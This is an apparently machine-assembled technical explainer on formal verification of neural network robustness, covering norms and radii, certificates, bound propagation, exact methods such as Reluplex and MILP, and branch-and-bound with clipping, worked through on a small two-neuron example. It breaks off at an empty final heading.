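# Formal verification of neural network robustness: what certificates prove, and for which norms and radii

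## Local robustness, norms and radii

Formal verification of neural network robustness means proving mathematically that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes by a limited amount. Most of the work concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary test images can be made to answer wrongly by a deliberately chosen change to the image, often one too slight for a person to notice. Testing can find such changes but cannot rule them out, because even a small image can be altered in far more ways than anyone could try. A proof covers every change within its stated limits, so anyone relying on it has to know those limits.

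### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 28 × 28 greyscale image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 of them. A 32 × 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, has 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers usually scale each value to between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, which multiply and add them using constants fixed during training. Between layers it applies a non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

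The network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the common name for these scores, logits. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people often read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so a proof about the predicted class can leave it out. The proof depends on the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives "horse" a score of 9.1, "deer" 6.4 and every other class less, the margin is 2.7, and the prediction remains "horse" as long as the margin stays above zero.

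An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a legitimate one but that the network misclassifies. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of such inputs to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem to find a harmful change. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and gave the phenomenon its name. Researchers call a program that searches for adversarial examples an attack. The word refers to the worst case, and as Brau and colleagues remark, the mathematics does not require anyone to intend harm. Harmful changes take little computation to find, but they rarely occur by chance unless they are fairly large.

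### What local robustness states

Take a classifier f, an input x, a norm p (a way of measuring the size of a change) and a number ε, the radius. The classifier is locally robust at x, in that norm and at that radius, if the following holds:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε, f predicts the same class at x′ as at x.

The inputs x′ that meet the condition make up the perturbation set, which is a ball centred on x. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define the property this way. Programs that check it usually use an equivalent condition on the margin. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, require the originally predicted class to score higher than every rival throughout the perturbation set. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) also counts ties as robust, so the two conditions disagree only when the smallest score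 difference is exactly zero.

A local robustness proof applies to a single input, so each image in a test set needs its own proof. It also applies to a single norm, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such proofs are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the image. A proof at radius ε also holds for every smaller radius, but it does not establish whether the network is robust beyond ε.

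Local robustness does not require the predicted class to be correct. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is useless but locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Less extreme cases are more troublesome in practice. If a network confidently misclassifies an image, a proof of local robustness establishes that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. An attacker may even have already altered the image, in which case the proof gives a lower bound on how far the image must be changed to restore the correct answer.

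Some definitions of local robustness include correctness. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), the network must return the true label at every point of the ball. This works for a test set, whose images are already labelled. A system in use has no true label to compare with, and Brau and colleagues see no current method that comes close to supplying one.

### Four ways to measure a change

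δ denotes the change x′ − x, with one entry for each number in the input. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines the general ℓp norm of δ as the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The table applies the four cases relevant here to δ = (0.3, −0.4).

| Measure | Size of a change | Size of (0.3, −0.4) | Ball in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change to any coordinate | 0.4 | square with sides parallel to the axes |
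| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | disc |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | square standing on a corner |
| ℓ0 | number of coordinates that change | 2 | for a count of 1, a cross of two lines through x |

An ℓ∞ ball lets every colour value in an image change by up to the same amount, and any number of values can change at once. It suits disturbances that alter the whole image slightly. An ℓ2 ball limits the total energy of the noise, which may be spread thinly over the whole image or concentrated in one region. An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

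An ℓ1 total grows with the number of coordinates, so *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) states the budget as a mean per coordinate and multiplies it by three times height times width to get the total for a colour image. A mean of 1/255 gives a total of about 12 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 590 for a 224 × 224 image.

ℓ0, the number of coordinates a perturbation changes, is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double that number. It suits perturbations that change a few pixels a great deal, such as dead spots on a sensor. Carlini and Wagner, like Deng and colleagues, count a pixel in a colour image once, whether one of its colours changes or all three. A changed pixel may take any value in the permitted range, and the perturbation set is a union of pieces, one for each choice of pixels. For five pixels of a 28 × 28 image, Deng and colleagues put the number of choices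 at about 2.4 × 10¹².

All four are proxies for what a person would regard as a small change. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance of this kind measures human perception perfectly, and leave the search for a better one to others.

### What 8/255 means

The most common radius is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is divided by 255 to give a value from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255, or about 0.0314, lets every colour value move up or down by eight of the original steps, so 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. A radius is meaningful only together with its norm. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), the "medium" budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, but the larger number does not mean a larger disturbance.

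Changes of 8/255, often described as invisible, are hard to see but sometimes detectable. In the user study of *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick out the altered photograph in each of 30 pairs per level of change. They succeeded 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255, where guessing would give 50%. At 4/255 they were right only 35% of the time, worse than guessing, so the figures are rough. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares altered and original images on LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual difference. Attacks at 8/255 scored 0.067 on average, close to the 0.074 for cropping the picture by two pixels and resizing it. On a minority of images, a viewer could see the change on close inspection.

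On small images, a perturbation of 8/255 can change what the image appears to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a highly robust CIFAR-10 network at this radius and collected the 2,629 altered images that it misclassified. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled them. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. Even under this lenient test, 727 images failed, and 39% of those looked like a different class to both the network and most of the human raters. The study is small and its human raters were all from the research team, but it suggests that a network should sometimes not be required to predict the same class everywhere in the ball, because some images in the ball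 show something else.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large for anyone to see where the class changes. The following one has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B. Its margin function, the score of A minus the score of B, is

m(x) = 2·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 1.

The network predicts A when m is positive and B when m is negative. At the input x = (2, 0), the two ReLUs receive 4 and 2, so m = 2·4 − 2 + 1 = 7 and the network predicts A.

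Near this input, both ReLUs receive positive numbers and pass them on unchanged, so the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1. It equals 7 at the input, and how far a change of size ε can lower it towards 0 depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, the worst change lowers both coordinates by ε, which reduces the margin by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. In ℓ1, it lowers only x₂, which has the larger coefficient, and reduces the margin by 4ε. In ℓ2, it moves in the direction opposite to the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, and reduces the margin by 5ε. In general, the minimum of a linear function over an ℓp ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the ℓq norm of its coefficients, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this rule for networks of any size.

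| Norm | Loss of margin per unit of ε | True radius | Nearest point with m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.4 | (1.16, −1.12) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.75 | (2, −1.75) |

The calculation assumed that both ReLUs stay active. The quantity 2x₁ + x₂ is positive throughout all three balls. In some places x₁ − 2x₂ is negative, but there the subtracted term is zero and the margin is greater than 1, so the class does not change any closer than calculated.

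Cullen and colleagues define the true radius as the infimum of the distances from x to inputs with a different class. The small network has a tie at exactly that distance, and its prediction changes just past it. For example, at (0.9, −1.1), an ℓ∞ distance of 1.1 from x, the margin is −0.7 and the network predicts B.

So one network at one input has three correct radii, and "robust up to 1.75" and "robust up to 1" may both describe the same network. Under ℓ0, which counts changed coordinates, robustness to a single change also depends on the range of values x₂ can take, which the other three measures did not require. Changing x₁ alone can never turn the answer to B, but changing x₂ alone does so once x₂ falls below −1.75.

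### Certificates and verifiers

A certificate is a proof that local robustness holds at one input, for a stated norm and radius. The proof may be deterministic or have a stated probability of error. Brau and colleagues use the word for the proven radius itself, and both usages are common. The proven radius may be much smaller than the true one. For the small network, a proof that the class is constant up to 0.6 in ℓ∞ is a valid certificate, although the true radius is 1.

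A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It takes a network and a perturbation set and gives one of three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. A counterexample is an input inside the perturbation set to which the network assigns another class. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similarly quick way to check a claimed proof.

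*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring rules that penalize wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. Each task consists of a network, a property (for example, robustness around one image for one ε) and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one error cancels the points from fifteen correct answers. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the counterexample.

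A verifier is sound if it never answers "proven" when the property is false, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. Neither is enough on its own, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proven" is complete. Deng and colleagues prove the two properties of their verifier in separate theorems. The verifier passes its hardest subproblems to an outside optimisation program, so it is sound only if that program is sound, and complete only if that program is both sound and complete.

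For the small network at (2, 0), take an ℓ∞ radius of 0.9. The class is constant within that radius, and a complete verifier will eventually prove it, either by bounding the margin from below or by working through the cases. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", from which the user learns nothing about the network. At a radius of 1.1, a sound verifier can never return "proven", however long it runs. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers are slow, and they get slower as the network gains layers.

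### Global robustness, random noise and failed attacks

No nontrivial classifier can guarantee, across all inputs, that any two within ε of each other receive the same class. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because inputs on either side of the boundary between two classes can be arbitrarily close together. The small network has such a boundary running through (1, −1).

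Some definitions avoid this problem by making exceptions near the decision boundary. An earlier definition by Athavale and co-workers applies only to inputs that the network classifies with confidence above some threshold. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues weaken it further, so that a pair of inputs counts as a violation only if the network is confident about both and still gives them different classes. Suppose the threshold is 80% and a small change turns a dog at 95% confidence into a cat at 60%. The older definition counts this as a failure, but the newer one does not, on the reasoning that a careful operator would not act on a 60% answer anyway. Cullen and colleagues describe a related approach in which the classifier may abstain, so that a strip of inputs on which it abstains separates the classes.

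These proofs are still far harder than local ones. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work handled networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons and that their own tool handles up to 500, while local verifiers handle thousands. The usual substitute is to test local robustness at a sample of inputs and use the share that passes as an estimate for the whole network, but this proves nothing about inputs outside the sampled balls.

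A network can be very accurate on noisy data without being locally robust, because that accuracy is an average over random changes. For example, the small network is not locally robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.2, which is past the true radius. But class B occupies only a triangle in one corner of the square around (2, 0), about 1.4% of its area, so uniform random noise of that size leaves the answer unchanged 98.6% of the time.

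Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to provable local robustness. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. On average, a verifier could prove local robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 for 54.3% of 100 test images, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points. The verifier had five minutes per image, so some of the unproven images may also be robust.

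Published figures for empirical robust accuracy count the images on which a stated attack failed, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. On the small network at radius 1.2, an attack that tries 50 random points has about an even chance of missing every counterexample, whereas one that follows the slope of the margin finds one by going directly to the correct corner.

The same thing has happened on a larger scale. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, which succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. As they explained, a successful attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a proof gives a lower bound. If an attack on the small network finds the point (0.9, −1.1) and a verifier proves robustness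 up to 0.6, the ℓ∞ radius lies between 0.6 and 1.1. Only a better proof can raise the lower bound, however many further attacks fail.

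## Proving robustness by bounds and by exhaustive search

To prove local robustness, a verifier must show that the margin stays above zero throughout the perturbation set. It usually does this by computing a lower bound on the margin that holds across the whole set. Deterministic verifiers do this for the trained network without retraining it or adding noise to its inputs. Some compute a quick bound that may be far below the true minimum. Others search the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs until they determine whether the minimum is positive. The strongest current tools compute quick bounds within such a search.

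### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of the bounding methods because it uses only arithmetic on ranges. It starts with the range of each input coordinate and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron could take. To find the lower end of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives both ends of the new range.

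The margin of the small network was

m(x) = 2·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 1,

and the input was (2, 0). At an ℓ∞ radius of ε, x₁ lies between 2 − ε and 2 + ε, and x₂ between −ε and ε. The first ReLU then receives a value within 3ε of 4, and the second a value within 3ε of 2. The margin is lowest if the first ReLU receives its lowest value and the second its highest:

m ≥ 2(4 − 3ε) − (2 + 3ε) + 1 = 7 − 9ε.

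This is positive for ε below 7/9, so intervals certify a radius of about 0.778, although the true radius is 1.

The difference arises because no single input produces both extremes. The first ReLU receives its lowest value when x₁ = 2 − ε, and the second its highest when x₁ = 2 + ε. In the real network, a drop in x₁ lowers both ReLUs and the effects partly cancel, so x₁ has a coefficient of 4 − 1 = 3. Interval propagation treats the two ranges as independent, so it adds the effects and gets 4 + 1 = 5. In a deep network, this loss of precision recurs at every layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes interval propagation as the fastest of the bounding methods and the least precise.

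### Linear bounds and the dual norm

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping each bound as a function of the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, one of the standard versions. DeepPoly, another widely used method, works in much the same way.

The method first needs a range [l, u] for each ReLU's input. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is active throughout the ball and passes its input unchanged. If u is at most zero, its output is always zero. Neither case requires approximation. The remaining ReLUs, with l < 0 < u, are called unstable, and the method encloses each between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. The region between the lines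 contains the true ReLU, along with input-output pairs that the network can never produce. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the lines and the ReLU the relaxation error.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces every output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and every output that has a negative weight with its upper line. Both replacements can only make the sum smaller. The result is a linear function of the values in the layer before, and repeating the step layer by layer leads to a linear function of the input:

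m(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the ball.

The verifier finds the ranges l and u by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron in turn, starting with the first layer, as if that neuron were the output.

The last step is to minimise a·x + c over the ball, by the same rule for linear functions as in the hand calculation. Around an input x₀, the minimum is

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

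The norm ‖·‖q is called the dual norm of ℓp. For ℓ∞, it is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Zhang and colleagues prove the formula for every p ≥ 1. The choice of norm affects the calculation only where this formula is applied, which is in the final bound and in the ranges of the hidden neurons.

Both ReLUs in the small network are stable up to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/3, so the method makes no approximation and gives the same exact margin as the hand calculation, with a = (3, 4) and c = 1.

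At a radius of 0.96, the first ReLU is still stable, but the second receives values from −0.88 to 4.88. Its weight in the margin is −1, so the method uses its upper line, which is about 0.847z + 0.746, where z is the value it receives. The lower bound on the margin becomes

3.153x₁ + 3.694x₂ + 0.254.

At (2, 0) this equals 6.56. The coefficients add up to 6.847, and 6.847·0.96 = 6.573, so the lowest value over the square is 6.56 − 6.573 = −0.013. The true minimum is 7 − 7·0.96 = 0.28, so the network is robust at this radius, but the linear bound narrowly fails to prove it. Intervals give a lower bound of −1.64.

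The table shows the largest radius each method certifies. For ℓ2 and ℓ1, the interval row uses first-layer ranges computed over the ball itself.

| Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.778 | 1.043 | 1.167 |
| Linear bounds | 0.958 | 1.341 | 1.75 |
| True radius | 1 | 1.4 | 1.75 |

On this network, the linear bound is exact for the ℓ1 ball but loose for the ℓ∞ square. At the worst point of the ℓ1 ball, (2, −1.75), the second ReLU's input is at the top of its range, where the upper line touches the ReLU. At the worst corner of the ℓ∞ square, the input is in the middle of its range, where the line lies above the ReLU.

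Tools differ mainly in how they choose the slope α of the lower line. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, as does *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*. CROWN chooses α separately for each neuron, and Zhang and colleagues report that this gives certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step adjustment like the one used to train networks. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early leaves the bound looser but still valid. The small network has no slopes to adjust, because only the upper line of the second ReLU affects the bound.

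Other tools describe the possible values of a layer as a geometric set. According to the tools' own descriptions, printed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), CORA and PyRAT propagate zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides, while nnenum and NNV propagate more flexible shapes called star sets. Zonotopes are closely related to linear bounds. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that bounding each ReLU between two lines of equal slope produces a zonotope.

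### Exact methods and their worst case

An exact method must handle each ReLU's two states, active and inactive, directly. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these states. Within each combination the network is linear, so the minimum is easy to compute, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether the perturbation set contains an input that violates the property. Checking a proposed violation is quick, but nobody knows an algorithm that always decides whether one exists in time polynomial in the network's size. Such an algorithm would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems that have resisted efficient solution for decades, so most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

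The result concerns the worst case over all networks and properties, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. For example, the small network has two ReLUs and so four combinations, but at radius 0.96 only one ReLU is unstable, which leaves two cases. Below radius 2/3 there is only one case. On the usual assumption, the result rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, but it allows fast verifiers that sometimes answer "unknown". Better hardware and algorithms can extend the range of networks that people verify in practice, but some networks will always fall outside it.

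Katz and colleagues built a verifier, Reluplex, to exploit the difference between worst and typical cases. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) method, which means it combines a search through logical cases with a solver for a particular kind of mathematics, in this case linear arithmetic. Reluplex looks for a counterexample. It gives every ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and writes the rest of the network and the property as linear equations and bounds. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, can find values that satisfy these constraints, but it cannot express a ReLU.

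Reluplex therefore starts with values that satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds or some ReLUs. It picks one violation, corrects it with the same operations that simplex uses, and repeats, since each correction may create new violations elsewhere. It only occasionally has to split a ReLU, which means assuming that the unit is active, then trying the inactive case if that leads to a contradiction. If no violations remain, the values describe a counterexample, and if every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made the search smaller by a factor of ten or more.

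They tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and advises the aircraft whether to turn. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and also proved local robustness around certain inputs. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had handled. But they have only five inputs, and Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for one example on a network of this size. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, splits problems into parts and solves them in parallel.

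Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) hands the same question to a general optimisation program. For an unstable ReLU with the range [l, u] that receives z and passes on y, the usual formulation adds a switch d that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

The constraints force y = z, the active state, when d = 1, and y = 0 when d = 0. The solver minimises the margin subject to the constraints of all the ReLUs. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. But z and y then only have to lie in a triangle, bounded above by the same line that CROWN uses and below by the ReLU itself. Tighter values of l and u make the triangle smaller, and a ReLU that turns out to be stable needs no switch.

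### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU over a given range. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Salman and colleagues studied the best bounds a verifier could get from these triangles. They showed that many fast verifiers, including CROWN and DeepPoly, approximately solve the linear program that the triangles define. Other verifiers start from the dual, an equivalent formulation that searches for the best lower bound directly, but they proved that the dual cannot give better bounds than the triangles allow. They call this common limit a convex relaxation barrier.

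The barrier applies to the small network at radius 0.96. The range of its unstable ReLU is already exact, and the margin depends only on the upper edge of the triangle, so no method of this kind can prove a better bound on the margin than −0.013.

To measure how much the barrier matters on trained networks, Salman and colleagues solved the linear program exactly, including separate programs for the lower and upper ends of every hidden neuron's range. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives the robust error of three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Robust error is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies some input within the radius. PGD, an attack that follows the slope of the network's error, gives a lower bound. MILP gives both a lower and an upper bound, and the relaxations give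 only upper bounds.

| Training | ℓ∞ radius | PGD attack, at least | MILP, between | Exact triangle program, at most | Fast relaxation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% and 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% and 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To lower a relaxation's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

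For the network trained on adversarial examples, MILP proved that at least 65.6% of the images are classified correctly throughout the ball. The exact triangle program certified only 38.4%, about 10 percentage points more than the fast relaxation, despite using much more computation. At least 27 points of the triangle program's shortfall come from its relaxation, since MILP proved those images robust.

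The network in the last row behaves differently because its training made a bound of this type tight. MILP settled all its images within the limit of one hour per image, but ran out of time on many images for the other two networks. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends heavily on how it was trained, even when the architecture is the same.

Salman and colleagues point to several sources of the looseness. Each unstable ReLU adds some error, and loose ranges in early layers make the ranges in later layers looser. The relaxation also treats the neurons in a layer separately, although they depend on the same inputs and cannot all reach their extremes at the same time.

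A verifier can get past the barrier by using information that the triangle leaves out. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does so while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle treats the value that a ReLU receives as a single number with a range, whereas a tighter relaxation can also use the separate quantities that make it up. On the small network at radius 0.96, the output of the second ReLU satisfies

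ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) ≤ x₁ − (37/24)x₂ + 0.44.

The inequality holds at all four corners of the square, and because a ReLU of a linear function is convex, it also holds everywhere inside. Using the right-hand side in place of the upper line raises the bound from −0.013 to 0.28, which is the true minimum. There are generally many such inequalities, and a verifier has to find the useful ones. The paper's fast algorithm beats the best result the triangles allow.

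A verifier can also relax several neurons together, so that the region reflects which combinations of their values can occur. Semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation, also gives tighter bounds than linear programs, but it needs so much computation that *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes it as hard to scale to deeper networks.

### Branch and bound

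Most leading verifiers deal with the barrier by splitting the problem. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a form of branch and bound that first computes a quick lower bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier selects an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. It bounds each subproblem, closes those with a positive bound and splits the others again.

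At radius 0.96, splitting on the second ReLU is enough to prove the small network robust. If that ReLU is active, the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1, whose minimum over the square is 0.28. If it is inactive, its term disappears and the margin is 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, whose minimum over the square is 3.24. Both minima are positive, so the network is robust at this radius. Each minimum is taken over the whole square, although its case applies to only part of it. The proof still holds because the minimum over that part cannot be lower.

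The same split finds the counterexample at radius 1.1. The bound for the active case is −0.7, at the point (0.9, −1.1). The second ReLU receives 3.1 there, so it is active and the point is a real counterexample. If the ReLU had been inactive there, the point would have proved nothing, and the search would have had to continue.

Branch and bound is complete because the splitting has to end. Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed state, no approximation remains, and a linear program can find the exact minimum in each case. In practice, the search must finish long before it has split every unstable ReLU. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that the number of subproblems grows exponentially and that verifiers recompute bounds after each split to slow the growth.

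The order of the splits strongly affects how long the search takes. Some ReLUs hardly influence the margin, and splitting one of them produces two subproblems almost as hard as the original. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes several rules for choosing which ReLU to split. One of them, BaBSR, uses the bounds and weights to estimate how much each split would improve the result. Marabou has its own rule, which estimates how strongly each ReLU affects the total amount by which the current solution violates the constraints. A poor choice can slow the search but cannot make a proof wrong.

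A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the small network's square in half at x₁ = 2 and applying linear bounds to each half gives minima of 0.104 and 3.16. Both are positive, so this is again a proof. Splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. An image has thousands of coordinates, and halving the range of one barely changes the problem. According to its description in the competition report, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

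α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines most of these techniques. Kaulen and colleagues list linear bounds with adjustable slopes, branch and bound, cutting planes, and, for smaller networks, MILP with ranges that α-CROWN has tightened beforehand. The β in the name refers to a way of including the splits in the bound itself. Plain linear propagation can fix a ReLU as inactive, but, like the calculation of 3.24 above, it still minimises over inputs for which the ReLU would be active. β-CROWN adds a multiplier for each split that penalises such inputs. The bound calculations consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

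### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but that excludes some of the false combinations the relaxation allows. A cut can link several neurons. For example, if one neuron can be active only when another is, the inequality d₁ ≤ d₂ between their switches adds this constraint, which the two separate triangles do not include. GCP-CROWN brought general cuts into linear bound propagation, and BICCOS is a later verifier that also uses cuts.

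*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools on the same networks. The table shows the percentage of test images each tool certified and the paper's upper limit for each network. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
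| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |

Cuts close almost the whole gap on the MNIST network. On CNN-B-Adv, which has the largest gap, they close 4 of 18 points, and clipping adds only half a point.

Clipping also uses linear inequalities, but to discard parts of the input region that no longer need checking. These inequalities can come from a bound that has just failed to verify the whole region. At radius 0.96, the linear bound on the small network is negative only in a triangle at the corner (1.04, −0.96), with sides about 0.004 long. The bound is positive in the rest of the square, so those inputs are already verified. A standard verifier that splits the input region would still divide the whole square, whereas clipping keeps only a small box around the triangle. Within the box, the second ReLU is always active,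 the margin is exactly linear, and a second pass proves a minimum of 0.28 without splitting.

Splitting on a ReLU also restricts the inputs. In the subproblem where the second ReLU is inactive, x₁ − 2x₂ cannot be positive. Since x₁ is at least 1.04 in the square, x₂ must be at least 0.52. Since x₂ is at most 0.96, x₁ can be at most 1.92. The remaining box has about a tenth of the original area, and the lower bound on the margin rises from 3.24 to 6.2. Zhou and colleagues call this method relaxed clipping. It replaces the permitted region with the smallest box that contains it, using one simple formula per coordinate.

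Their other method, complete clipping, uses the inequality itself. For a linear function a·x + c and a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, the exact minimum over an ℓ∞ ball is the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of

(a + βg)·x₀ − ε‖a + βg‖₁ + c + βh.

In the inactive case, a = (4, 2), c = 1, g = (1, −2) and h = 0. Setting β = 0 ignores the constraint and gives 3.24, while β = 1 gives the maximum, 6.2. A program can find the best β directly, because the slope of the expression changes only where a coefficient of a + βg passes through zero. The two methods agree in this example, but complete clipping can give a tighter bound when the constraint cuts diagonally across the box.

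Both methods also tighten the ranges of hidden neurons, which most verifiers compute only once, at the start, because updating them takes a lot of computation. For one network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues report 10 seconds per subproblem for a full recalculation and 0.3 seconds for an update after relaxed clipping. Tighter ranges shrink the triangles and make some unstable ReLUs stable. Sometimes the constraint excludes the entire box, so the verifier can close the subproblem at once.

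The benefit of clipping varies widely between problems. On lsnc, a set of problems about neural network controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the running time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. The tool proved the same 40 properties with and without clipping. On another set, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long, because each subproblem needed more work. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on that set. The clearest gain came on two stability problems for the controllers of simulated quadrotor drones. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish either in three days. With complete clipping, it proved one in about 22 hours and the other in about 29.

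### What "unknown" and a timeout mean

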